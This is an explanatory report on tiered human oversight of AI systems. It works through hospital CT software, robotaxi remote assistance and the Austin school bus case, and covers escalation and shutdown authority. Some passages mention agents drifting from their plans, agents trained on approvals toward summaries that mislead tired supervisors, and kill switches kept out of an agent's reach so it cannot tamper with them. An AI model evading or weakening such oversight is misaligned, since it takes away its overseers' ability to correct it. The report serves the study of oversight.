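# Tiered human oversight of autonomous AI systems: front-line operators, senior staff and escalation

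## What tiered oversight of an AI system is

In tiered human oversight, people at different levels have different powers over an AI system. Front-line operators handle individual cases as they come in. More senior staff take the cases that operators cannot settle or are not allowed to, look for patterns across many cases, and decide whether to change the system or switch it off. Robotaxi companies, hospitals and aviation all use versions of this kind of oversight.

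One example of tiered oversight is the supervision of software that checks head CT (computed tomography) scans for bleeding inside the skull, which doctors need to find quickly. The software highlights suspect regions, gives a probability of bleeding and moves worrying scans up the reading queue. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out who would supervise such a tool. A radiologist, the doctor who interprets the images, notices that the software has mistaken a harmless calcification for blood and corrects that patient's report. A senior radiologist audits past decisions. A clinical safety officer, who manages the risks that software poses to patients, watches for drift, a gradual change in the tool's accuracy as patients, scanners or protocols change. If the errors form a pattern, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical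 lead can suspend it for the conditions affected and report the fault to the vendor.

Correcting a report helps one patient, but the software may well repeat the mistake on the next similar scan. Suspending the software protects later patients but comes too late for anyone whose wrong report has already gone out. To protect both groups, a hospital needs people to correct individual reports and to suspend the software.

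Gaube and colleagues wrote the case as an illustration, and real hospitals often have less oversight than it describes. Radiology departments commonly leave AI tools unmonitored after installing them, according to Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. They proposed a separate program that rates how far to trust a haemorrhage tool's answer on each scan, without access to the tool's inner workings, and tried it on 2,919 studies. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), by the Royal College of Radiologists, gives departments in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) step-by-step guidance on this kind of monitoring. Its case studies include misdiagnosis in children and the effects of a software or scanner update. Gigiu (2025), an independent researcher, points out that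 the two NHS clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for developers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their software, do not define how to provide evidence of drift, so a clinical safety officer may have to watch for drift without agreed criteria for proving it.

### Autonomy, loops and control

Autonomy comes in degrees and attaches to particular decisions. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) uses a draft definition from the EU's AI Act that includes the phrase "varying levels of autonomy". For the purposes of oversight, an autonomous AI system is one that acts or decides by default, without waiting for a person. The CT tool is autonomous in reordering the worklist, but not in issuing diagnoses, since a radiologist signs every report.

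Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, turn this idea into a test. A person is in the loop if the system cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, a role they compare to a gate. A person is on the loop if the system decides by default but the person can prevent, change or override the result, a role they compare to a switch. The radiologist is in the loop for the diagnosis and on the loop for the order of the worklist. Their example is a car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Whether that car has a human in the loop depends on which decision is meant.

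People also shift from approving an AI system's actions in advance to interrupting it as it works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic on agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps. Experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often than others did, but they also interrupted it more often.

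In Baum and Laux's scheme, a person on the loop may step in while the system is running, review its logs later and adjust it, or set limits before it acts and revise them with experience. Only the person who steps in while it is running can override the decision at hand. An override replaces the system's output in one case and leaves the system unchanged, as when the radiologist rewrites a report. Retuning changes the settings, thresholds, software or model, so that future cases come out differently. In Laux's example of card fraud, developers fix the probability of fraud at which the system rejects a payment, and the system then rejects every payment above that figure with no further human judgement.

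Writers disagree about whether stopping a bad output counts as oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines control as the operational steps, before or during use, that prevent failures. It defines oversight as review after the event, or policy and governance, which works by finding failures, repairing them and giving people reasons to avoid further ones. By these definitions, a radiologist who fixes a report before it leaves the department exercises control, while a senior colleague who audits last month's reports exercises oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), regards real-time supervision as the most consequential kind of oversight, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Gaube and colleagues count both stopping bad outputs and reviewing them afterwards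 as oversight.

The disagreement is partly about where to draw a system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood describe a factory line with a human inspector at the end, which could be seen as a machine supervised from outside or as a single system that includes a person. The broad usage suits tiered arrangements better, since one hierarchy contains both the people who intervene and the people who review. The narrower distinction still matters because an organisation can let people examine a system without giving them the power to change what it does. The EDPS recalls that in 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.

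### The task layer and the oversight layer

The framework of Gaube and colleagues grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and draws on psychology, philosophy and law as well as computing. It defines human oversight as "deliberate human activity" meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Deliberate means that an organisation has assigned and trained people to do it. They monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Their oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe, so merely being present does not count for much. Baum and Laux reach the same conclusion from their own definitions, under which someone who clicks "approve" on every case without thinking is in the loop but is not an overseer.

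Human oversight can aim for three levels of effectiveness. The easiest to achieve is for people to take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. A harder one is for them to spot and override wrong outputs. The hardest is for them to rely on the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, up to the point where the two together do better than either alone.

The framework has two main layers. The task layer consists of the work of finding the haemorrhage, the software that helps, the radiologists who use it, and the protocols and computer systems around them. The oversight layer consists of the people, tools and rules for supervising that work, including the radiologists as well as the software. A hospital might respond to a run of errors by giving radiologists more training or changing the order in which they read scans, without changing the software.

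Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer often needs dividing into at least three kinds of oversight, and they describe each kind for the CT case.

| Kind of oversight | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists reporting scans | The AI's output on each scan, continuously, against their own reading | Ignore, correct or override the output; seek a second opinion; call in other specialists |
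| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, weekly or monthly and after incidents | Recalibrate or retrain the model, restrict its use, suspend it |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings and notices of harm, at set intervals and after serious incidents | Order retraining, impose sanctions, restrict or withdraw approval |

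In each kind of oversight, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then monitor again to see what the intervention did. The radiologist completes this cycle while reading a single scan. When the software flags a bleed that the image does not support, the radiologist judges that treating the patient for one would do harm, overrules the flag and edits the report. The safety team may take weeks to complete the cycle. If its members see a cluster of overrides, perhaps after a software update, they must determine whether the cause is drift, a confusing display or overworked staff before anyone decides on a remedy.

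The slow cycle depends on the fast one, because the safety team counts the radiologists' overrides. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026), a British paper, discusses software that would report healthy X-rays without a radiologist, and so without overrides to count. Hospitals normally check quality by auditing discrepancies between readers, but with no human reader there would be none to audit. The paper proposes that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal, because waiting for staff to report harmful errors would probably miss too many.

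First-line operators carry out the fast cycle, dealing with an AI system's individual cases as they arise, either by watching the system or by answering its requests. The senior tier consists of more experienced or more authorised staff, who receive the cases that the first line lacks the authority or ability to settle. Escalation means passing a case, or the authority to decide it, to a higher tier. In the framework, an operator escalates by flagging a risk they cannot fix themselves to the systemic layer. Radiologists also use "escalation" for calling a neurosurgeon about an urgent finding, but that call concerns the patient's treatment and may have nothing to do with the AI. An incident is an event in which the system caused harm, nearly did so, or went outside its permitted behaviour.

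The CT case does not make clear whether any one member of the systemic group holds stop authority, the right to halt the system without asking anyone first. The power to suspend the tool belongs to the group as a whole, which includes senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers, but in the worked example the clinical lead uses it. Gaube and colleagues also applied their template to hiring, air traffic control and automated insulin delivery, where the powers are divided differently.

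### Rank, time scale and function

"Tier" can refer to rank (junior or senior staff), time scale (this case or all future cases) or function (daily operations, engineering or compliance). The three mostly coincide in the CT example, where the reporting radiologist handles one scan as part of ordinary operations, while senior staff review months of scans and can change the system.

Seniority and oversight tier can easily differ. On a night shift, the person reading scans may be a consultant, senior in rank but doing first-line work. When a trainee asks that consultant for a second opinion, the case moves up in rank, but the question is still whether this patient has a bleed. A system designer who looks for drift is working on future cases and need not outrank any doctor. Higher-tier work may also require different expertise rather than more experience. Laux notes that someone auditing a hospital's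 AI for bias may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education. One person can also work in two tiers. A radiologist who overrides a report and then tells the safety team about a recurring error has used the software, overseen it, and supplied evidence for changing it. Gaube and colleagues accordingly describe their categories as roles, which individuals may combine.

Their own scheme mixes the meanings somewhat, though none of its three kinds of oversight is a rank. Real-time and systemic oversight differ in time scale. Compliance oversight differs in function, because compliance staff judge the system against formal requirements rather than local clinical preference. Under the general definition, compliance staff monitor the system in real time, but in the CT case they audit it periodically.

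The word "tier" is also used even more loosely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two tiers of human validation in Bedrock Agents, an Amazon Web Services product for building AI agents. In one, a person simply confirms a proposed action. In the other, control returns to a person, who can change the details or add context before anything happens. The same person could do both, so these tiers differ in how much the human does.

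A second check does not have to involve a second tier. Article 14(5) of the AI Act, which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reproduce in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people, who could be colleagues of equal rank, have separately verified and confirmed it.

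In practice, the danger is that staff escalate a problem to someone more senior who can't fix the system. Suppose a radiologist suspects that a scanner update has disrupted the AI software and consults the most senior doctor on duty. The patient gets the right diagnosis, but the fault remains because neither doctor told anyone who can retune the software.

### Why organisations use tiers

The oldest argument for tiers is that expertise is scarce. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, modelled firms in which it is hard to find the person who knows the answer to a problem. In such firms, it is natural for production workers to learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and for specialists to handle the exceptional or harder ones. Applied to AI oversight, this means that a hospital does not need its best neuroradiologist to check every scan.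 The argument depends on first-line operators being able to tell which cases are beyond them, which is a large assumption when software can look confident and be wrong.

Another reason for tiers is speed. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) observes that delays in reading brain scans are more frequent at night, when many patients arrive at once and when staff are few. A bleed may need surgery soon, so the doctor reading the scan has to be able to overrule the software at once. A decision to retrain the software can wait for a meeting and is probably better for the wait. But a hierarchy can also slow decisions down. Manheim and Homewood list tiered escalation among the mechanisms of oversight, and give slow response and institutional inertia as ways it fails. Where harm happens faster than a person can understand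 and react, adding more senior people does not help, and safety has to come from limits built into the system beforehand.

Laux draws a further argument from democratic theory. He argues that overseers are fallible and sometimes have bad incentives, and proposes a separation of powers as a remedy. First-degree overseers help shape the original decision, and second-degree overseers review it afterwards as a check. At Meta, the owner of Facebook, for example, human moderators rule on posts that the automated system has picked out, and a separate Oversight Board hears appeals. In 2022 the board restored a post that the company's partly automated process had removed. Baum and Laux add a reason specific to AI. First-line operators are often part of the process they are supposed to supervise, which weakens their critical distance, and an independent person at a higher layer can supply it.

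Which cases senior staff need to review depends on why the system has tiers. If the purpose is to save experts' time, they need to review only the cases that front-line operators escalate. To check the operators' work, they must also review cases that weren't escalated, including those the operators thought were fine.

The remaining reason for tiers is accountability, which partly means protecting the people at the bottom. When something goes wrong, whoever was at the controls tends to get the blame. The EDPS warns against using operators as scapegoats and would have investigators ask why an operator faced an unmanageable load of alerts, or procedures too thin to guide a timely response. Investigators have someone to ask only if a person above the operator was responsible for the alerts and procedures. As Sterz, Baum and colleagues point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*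 (2024), Article 26(2) of the AI Act also stresses that overseers need competence, training, authority and support, most of which an operator cannot provide alone. But extra tiers can also blur responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues worked through their hiring example, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

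## What first-line operators do and where they fail

First-line operators do one of two jobs. In continuous monitoring, the operator watches the system work and has to notice when something goes wrong. In request-driven assistance, the system works alone until it reaches a case it cannot resolve, then sends a question to the operator, so the system has to detect when it needs help.

A safety monitor riding in a robotaxi may miss a hazard by looking away at the wrong moment, or may see it and assume that the car has detected it too. Even a monitor who notices in time may not be ready to act. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article that draws lessons for AI from aviation, describes a "takeover challenge" in which people who have had little to do lose track of the situation before they must step in. Similarly, drivers who use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from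 the car ahead, can become less aware of hazards and slower to respond to them.

With request-driven assistance, operators do not have to monitor the machine, but they receive no request when it is confidently wrong. An operator who does receive a request has not seen what led up to it and has to answer from whatever the system shows. Many vehicles can also request help at once, as Waymo's robotaxis did during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025.

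A fleet's error rate depends heavily on how reliably its cars detect that they need help. Among situations that the fleet would get wrong without help, let *a* be the share in which the car requests it, *e* the share of operators' answers that are wrong, and *r* the share of wrong answers that the car rejects. The share that still goes wrong is (1 − *a*) + *a* × *e* × (1 − *r*). As an invented example, suppose cars request help in 900 of 1,000 such situations, operators answer 2% of the requests wrongly, and cars reject a third of the wrong answers. Operators' mistakes then cause 12 errors, and cars' failures to request help cause 100. Halving the operators' error rate would prevent 6 errors, while halving the number of times that cars fail to request help would prevent about 49.

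### Waymo's remote assistance

Robotaxi companies rely mainly on requests from their vehicles. In remote assistance, a person advises a self-driving vehicle from a distance while it continues to drive itself. In February 2026, US senator Edward J. Markey asked seven self-driving companies how they organise it. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Aurora's specialists can advise a truck but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it, and a truck that gets no reply carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A system's fallback state is the safe condition it enters when no human answers.

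Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, replied on 17 February in a letter from Ryan McNamara, its head of operations. About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. The agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. No agent watches a particular car, which is one reason McNamara rejects a comparison with flight dispatchers, who follow a flight throughout.

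When a car meets an ambiguous scene, it sends a request, and software matches it with an available agent certified for that type of request. The agent reviews the scene, replies, and returns to a shared pool to wait for the next request from any car. The exchange takes seconds on average. The car keeps driving autonomously while it waits, and McNamara writes that it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

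Some requests only require checking whether a cabin is empty or clean, while others require a path around an obstacle. Operators must pass a test for each type before they handle live requests, and their accounts give them access only to the tools they have qualified to use, so they can't exceed their authority by accident. The drawback is that the type of request determines who sees it before anyone has judged how serious the scene is.

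The car may also reject the advice. In one example McNamara cites, an agent suggested a route, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter it. With every software release, Waymo tests that its cars refuse unsafe paths.

Waymo staffs its Event Response Team, the tier above ordinary agents, with its most senior and experienced agents, all based in the United States. They respond to collisions, deal with police and riders, arrange towing, and collect photographs, police reports and sensor logs for reports to regulators. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, for example, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

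Senior agents can help even when someone else moves the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who climbed into a Waymo at the scene of a shooting in Austin. The officer, who was in contact with the company, took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car to a nearby garage. According to Waymo, the episode lasted under three minutes.

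The Event Response Team also has a tool for moving a stopped car. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained member can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. When McNamara wrote, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla gives its remote operators more direct control. They answer requests from the car or a rider, and they can change the car's path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, or reboot its systems. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, they may drive the car themselves as a last resort, to avoid waiting for a first responder or field representative to recover a badly placed car. An operator can take over driving only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph.

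Remote operators can drive badly even at low speed, though low speed makes a crash milder. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports two crashes in Austin while remote operators were driving. Both cars carried a safety monitor and no passengers. According to Electrek (2026), the first operator drove over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph in July 2025, and the second hit a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026. Both speeds were within Tesla's limit. Both crashes happened after the safety monitor had escalated by asking for help. A third crash under remote control followed in Houston. As Electrek points out, Tesla does not disclose how often its operators intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate or compare remote driving with leaving the car where it is until someone arrives.

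Zoox, another robotaxi company, takes an approach closer to Waymo's. Its remote staff, whom it calls tacticians, can assess a scene or suggest a path but cannot drive. Zoox describes them as monitoring the fleet, although they take part in a car's decisions only after the car requests help. The company tracks how busy its centres are. When the load rises, it can bring in more tacticians, move sessions to another centre, or reduce demand for help by making fewer robotaxis available.

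| Company | What starts a session | The most that remote staff can do | How the company checks their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A request from the car | Suggest a path; senior agents can also prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | Sampled reviews, monthly coaching, new certification every six months |
| Tesla | A request from the car or a rider | Drive the car at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Weekly audits of selected sessions, random audits of help requests |
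| Zoox | A request from the car | Suggest a path | Supervision in real time, regular tests and audits |

### What the companies would not disclose

Markey also asked how often remote staff help the vehicles and how often their input changes what a vehicle does. All seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo also withheld its internal rules, including its escalation procedures, and its records of incidents involving remote assistance, calling them confidential business information. Outsiders therefore know roughly what the Event Response Team does, but not exactly when an ordinary agent must hand over to it.

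McNamara argues that the number of requests is not material because cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but not to reporting the share of sessions that changed the car's plan, which Markey also asked for.

The figures Waymo did release are consistent with very different rates of requests for help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent works. If a request took 30 seconds and agents were busy half the time, each would handle 60 requests an hour, and the fleet would need help about once every 6 miles. If agents were busy only 5% of the time, the fleet would need help about once every 57 miles.

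Motional released one trend, a fall in the share of its remote interactions that concerned unusual stationary obstacles, from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by March 2026. The company attributes the fall to better lane changes and avoidance, which is plausible, but the share doesn't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

Markey's office raised two concerns about Waymo's staff. Waymo was the only company with agents overseas, and the half of its agents who work in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules, and it keeps the most complex tasks for agents in the United States.

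The office also worried about latency, the delay in sending information between vehicle and operator. The average one-way delays that companies reported ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives medians of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. The delay should matter less when the car keeps control and the human only advises. It is more serious for Tesla's operators, who may drive the car themselves, but Tesla gave no figure.

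Finally, the office doubted the companies' claim that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, because of what happened in Austin a few weeks before Markey sent his letters.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side, were extended, so Texas law required drivers to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what happened next.

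An empty Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

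The system worked as Waymo's letter describes until the agent answered. The car stopped, detected its own uncertainty and sent the agent a clear question. The agent answered incorrectly, and the car left a safe position as a result.

The car can reject an agent's advice, which is a good protection when the car has evidence of its own, as it had about the cyclist. But the advice is hardest to check on the questions where the car most needs it. The car in Austin did not reject the advice, perhaps because it had little basis for doing so. It had requested help because it was uncertain whether the signals were active.

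Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation, though the evidence does not rule them out. The agent was in Michigan, and the office was mainly concerned about the licences of staff in the Philippines. The car had already stopped for the bus before it sent the question, so a delay of a fraction of a second should not have hidden the signals.

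The question may not have belonged with a senior agent. Any competent driver can recognise flashing lights and a stop arm, and long experience with collisions and police would not necessarily help someone see them. The NTSB's preliminary report does not identify the agent's tier, so a member of the Event Response Team may even have given the answer.

The argument for escalation is that a wrong "no" could have led the car to hit a child, while a wrong "yes" would only have delayed it briefly. Waymo could let any agent tell a car to stay but require a senior agent, or a second agent of any rank, to confirm that it may go. A slow reply would do little harm because the car would stand still while it waited.

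Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, would leave the car less discretion. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he argues that any need to move can wait until the bus door has closed and the signals are off. On this view, the car could have stayed where it was without anyone's approval.

Waiting can also cause problems, because a car that misidentifies a parked bus as a loading one could block a lane for a long time. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up school buses. An agent's answer is useful when the car detects a bus but no sign of flashing lights. When the car detects signs that the lights may be on, it should stay stopped and keep checking, and one agent's "no" should not be enough to release it. In Austin, first-line agents could reasonably have been asked the question, but they should not have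 had the sole power to send the car forward.

The NTSB's preliminary report, released on 3 March 2026, did not determine a probable cause. The agency later added another Waymo school bus event, from 25 March, to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, has begun reviewing whether Waymo's December 2025 software recall fixed the wider problem, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

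### Attention and automation bias

People are poor at watching for rare events. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* recounts a classic study in which participants monitored a visual process for occasional signals. Even highly motivated participants struggled to keep up their attention for more than about half an hour. The article adds that jobs with a lot of monitoring and little direct activity bring high stress and poor health.

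This evidence applies most directly to people who watch a machine for hours, such as safety monitors. It applies less well to an agent who handles one short request after another, because each request gives the agent something to do. An agent can still become careless with repetition, especially if nearly all the questions are easy. As a system improves, its failures become rarer, which makes a monitor's job harder. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the cases that still need a human.

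Automation bias is over-trust in a machine's output. It can lead people to accept a wrong answer, or to do nothing because the machine has not raised an alarm. The Co-Pilot article reports both errors among pilots in the early years of autopilots. People are also more likely to agree with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. For example, seeing the software's verdict before the scan can anchor a radiologist's judgment.

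The Austin event does not fit this pattern very well. The car had stopped for the bus but then relied on the human agent's wrong answer, so telling agents to be more sceptical of the machine might not have prevented the error.

Supervisors of AI agents both watch a stream of actions and answer requests for approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how people cope. An agent can produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Users who must repeatedly approve its actions develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

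Expertise only partly protects operators from over-relying on an agent. In one of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues review, experienced software developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault. The developers were more likely to over-rely on the agent when working slightly outside their expertise, for instance in an unfamiliar programming language.

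Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, tired users who approve confident, easily skimmed summaries will reward the agent for producing more of them. The next supervisor then has less information for judging the agent's work. They present this as a risk and do not measure it in a deployed system.

Mitchell and colleagues' boldest claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence is mixed. Some comes from developers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and some from a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task quite different from supervising an agent. They report mostly the direction of such effects, not their size, so an organisation cannot use their review to estimate how quickly a supervisor's judgement declines. The Anthropic measurements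 described earlier are partly evidence against the claim, since experienced users gave agents more freedom but also interrupted them more often. People who approve fewer individual actions may be saving their attention for the ones that matter.

### Remedies

Limiting how long anyone monitors continuously is the most direct remedy. May Mobility gives its remote agents a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from their desks, and they can report fatigue without fear of retaliation. Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift in active work. None of the companies' replies to Markey include error rates by hour of the shift, which would show whether these schedules are short enough.

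Mitchell and colleagues suggest that supervisors counter automation bias by recording their own view before they see the machine's output. This prevents anchoring and leaves a record for later review. An AI agent could also request approval only at consequential steps, or submit a finished group of related actions for a single review, while software checks whatever needs no judgement. These changes would reduce the number of approvals and leave more time for each, but they depend on someone choosing the right steps to stop at.

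Managers can test attention directly by planting known errors, called canaries, in the machine's output and checking whether the supervisor catches them. Canaries have an advantage over ordinary audits because the right answer is known beforehand, but a small number proves little. A supervisor who misses one error in ten would still catch all of 20 planted errors about 12% of the time. Managers can also look for review times that fall while approval rates hold steady, which may mean that people have stopped reading or that they have become quicker. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

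Practicing without the machine helps supervisors keep the skills they need to judge it. Pilots do this in simulators, where instructors inject faults for them to diagnose. May Mobility does something similar on a smaller scale. When reviewers find a session an agent could have handled better, the company turns it into a training simulation and counsels the agent individually.

Incentives can weaken first-line oversight. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time. If an agent makes a mistake, it immediately withdraws their certification until they retrain. Measuring speed makes sense when a car may be blocking traffic, but it could encourage agents to rush when a car is stopped at a school bus. Immediate decertification removes unreliable agents quickly, but it might discourage agents from reporting errors that nobody else has noticed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing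 productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

There is much less evidence about how well these remedies work than about the problems they address. Mitchell and colleagues do not estimate how many errors each would prevent, and they note early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. In 2025, TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the training and procedures in Waymo's remote assistance programme. It visited a facility for several days and confirmed that the programme followed the industry's best-practice guidance. Waymo has not published how often its agents give wrong answers, or how often its cars reject them.

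## Which incidents go to senior staff

Waymo's ordinary agents hand collisions to its Event Response Team, and few people would dispute that crashes should go to senior staff. But other dangerous cases look routine when they arrive, so an organisation has to decide in advance which signs staff should escalate and who will look for them.

### Six triggers for escalation

Most cases that deserve escalation show at least one of six triggers.

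| Trigger | Who can detect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: the case did serious harm or could have | The machine's sensors, the operator, or outsiders such as police | A robotaxi hits a pedestrian |
| Irreversibility: nobody can undo the next step | Designers, who can list such steps beforehand; the machine, which can pause at them | An AI agent is about to delete the only copy of a company's records |
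| Novelty: the case is unlike those the system or operator has met | The operator; the machine, less reliably | A CT scan shows an implant of a kind the software's developers never tested |
| Doubt: the right answer is unclear | The machine, from a low confidence score; the operator | A benefits claimant's income records conflict with what they declared |
| Lack of authority: the operator may not take the step needed | The operator, if the rules are clear; software that blocks the step | A radiologist thinks the whole hospital should stop using a tool |
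| Pattern: minor cases together point to a fault | Senior staff who review records; regulators and researchers | Overrides double after a scanner update |

Severity should include harm that nearly happened. The Waymo that passed a loading school bus in Austin hit nobody, so operators told to escalate only injuries and damage would have treated the error as an ordinary session.

Irreversibility can be a reason to escalate even when the stakes look small. If an AI agent emails a customer's file to the wrong address, nobody can take it back. Designers can list many such actions before a system goes into use and program it to pause before each one. This is probably the easiest escalation trigger to automate.

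Escalation based on a system's own uncertainty is harder to automate. The EDPS warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and carry on anyway, unless its designers have built in an explicit way to hand the case over. A system can also be wrong without registering any uncertainty. The EDPS gives the example of Babylon Health's symptom checker, which an NHS service offered to patients. It failed to detect some serious conditions, including heart attacks.

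Operators who lack the authority to correct an error have to refer it to their managers, but this helps only if the managers want to hear about it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had formal authority to override the algorithm. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up. Advisers under those managers had little reason to bring them doubtful cases.

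Patterns are visible only across several cases, so someone has to look for them. Senior staff can review a sample of decisions, but they then find errors only after the decisions have taken effect. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

AI agents need similar triggers, because nobody can approve every step of a long task. In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend that people make decisions at set points, which designers and deployers choose according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They cite Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, matched its checks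 to the stakes. It asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

IMDA's triggers mostly concern an action the agent is about to take, so they could miss a fault that shows up only across many ordinary actions. Bengio and colleagues would relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. That is reasonable for frequent, reversible actions, where mistakes are noticed quickly and do little harm. But a good record on those actions is weak evidence that the agent will handle a rare, irreversible one well, so irreversible actions should be the last to stop requiring approval.

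### Stop first, escalate afterwards

A faulty system can keep doing harm while an operator waits for a senior colleague to reply. One solution is a rule that operators stop the system before escalating. Front-line operators then have the authority to stop the system, and senior staff decide whether to restart it.

Stopping and restarting require different knowledge. An operator can reasonably stop a system on suspicion alone, because a needless stop usually causes only a delay. To restart it safely, someone has to find out what went wrong and whether it could happen again, which may take engineers, logs and a comparison with other cases. Restarting is also rarely as urgent as stopping.

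The rule would be unworkable if every restart needed senior approval. When a robotaxi stops for a school bus, it should move off once the bus has gone, and a front-line operator can confirm that the road is clear. The operator should refer the restart to senior staff if they suspect a fault in the system itself, because the same fault could affect the next case. If even trivial stops led to an inquiry, operators would soon learn to avoid stopping the system.

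The EDPS notes that operators may still let an output stand because they fear the consequences if they override the system and it later proves right. An organisation that wants operators to use their authority to stop the system has to accept some needless stops without punishing anyone for them.

The shutdown mechanism also has to work. Bengio and colleagues recommend building it outside the AI agent's own reasoning, so that the agent cannot tamper with it. They cite an IMDA case study that recommends running kill switches on a separate control system.

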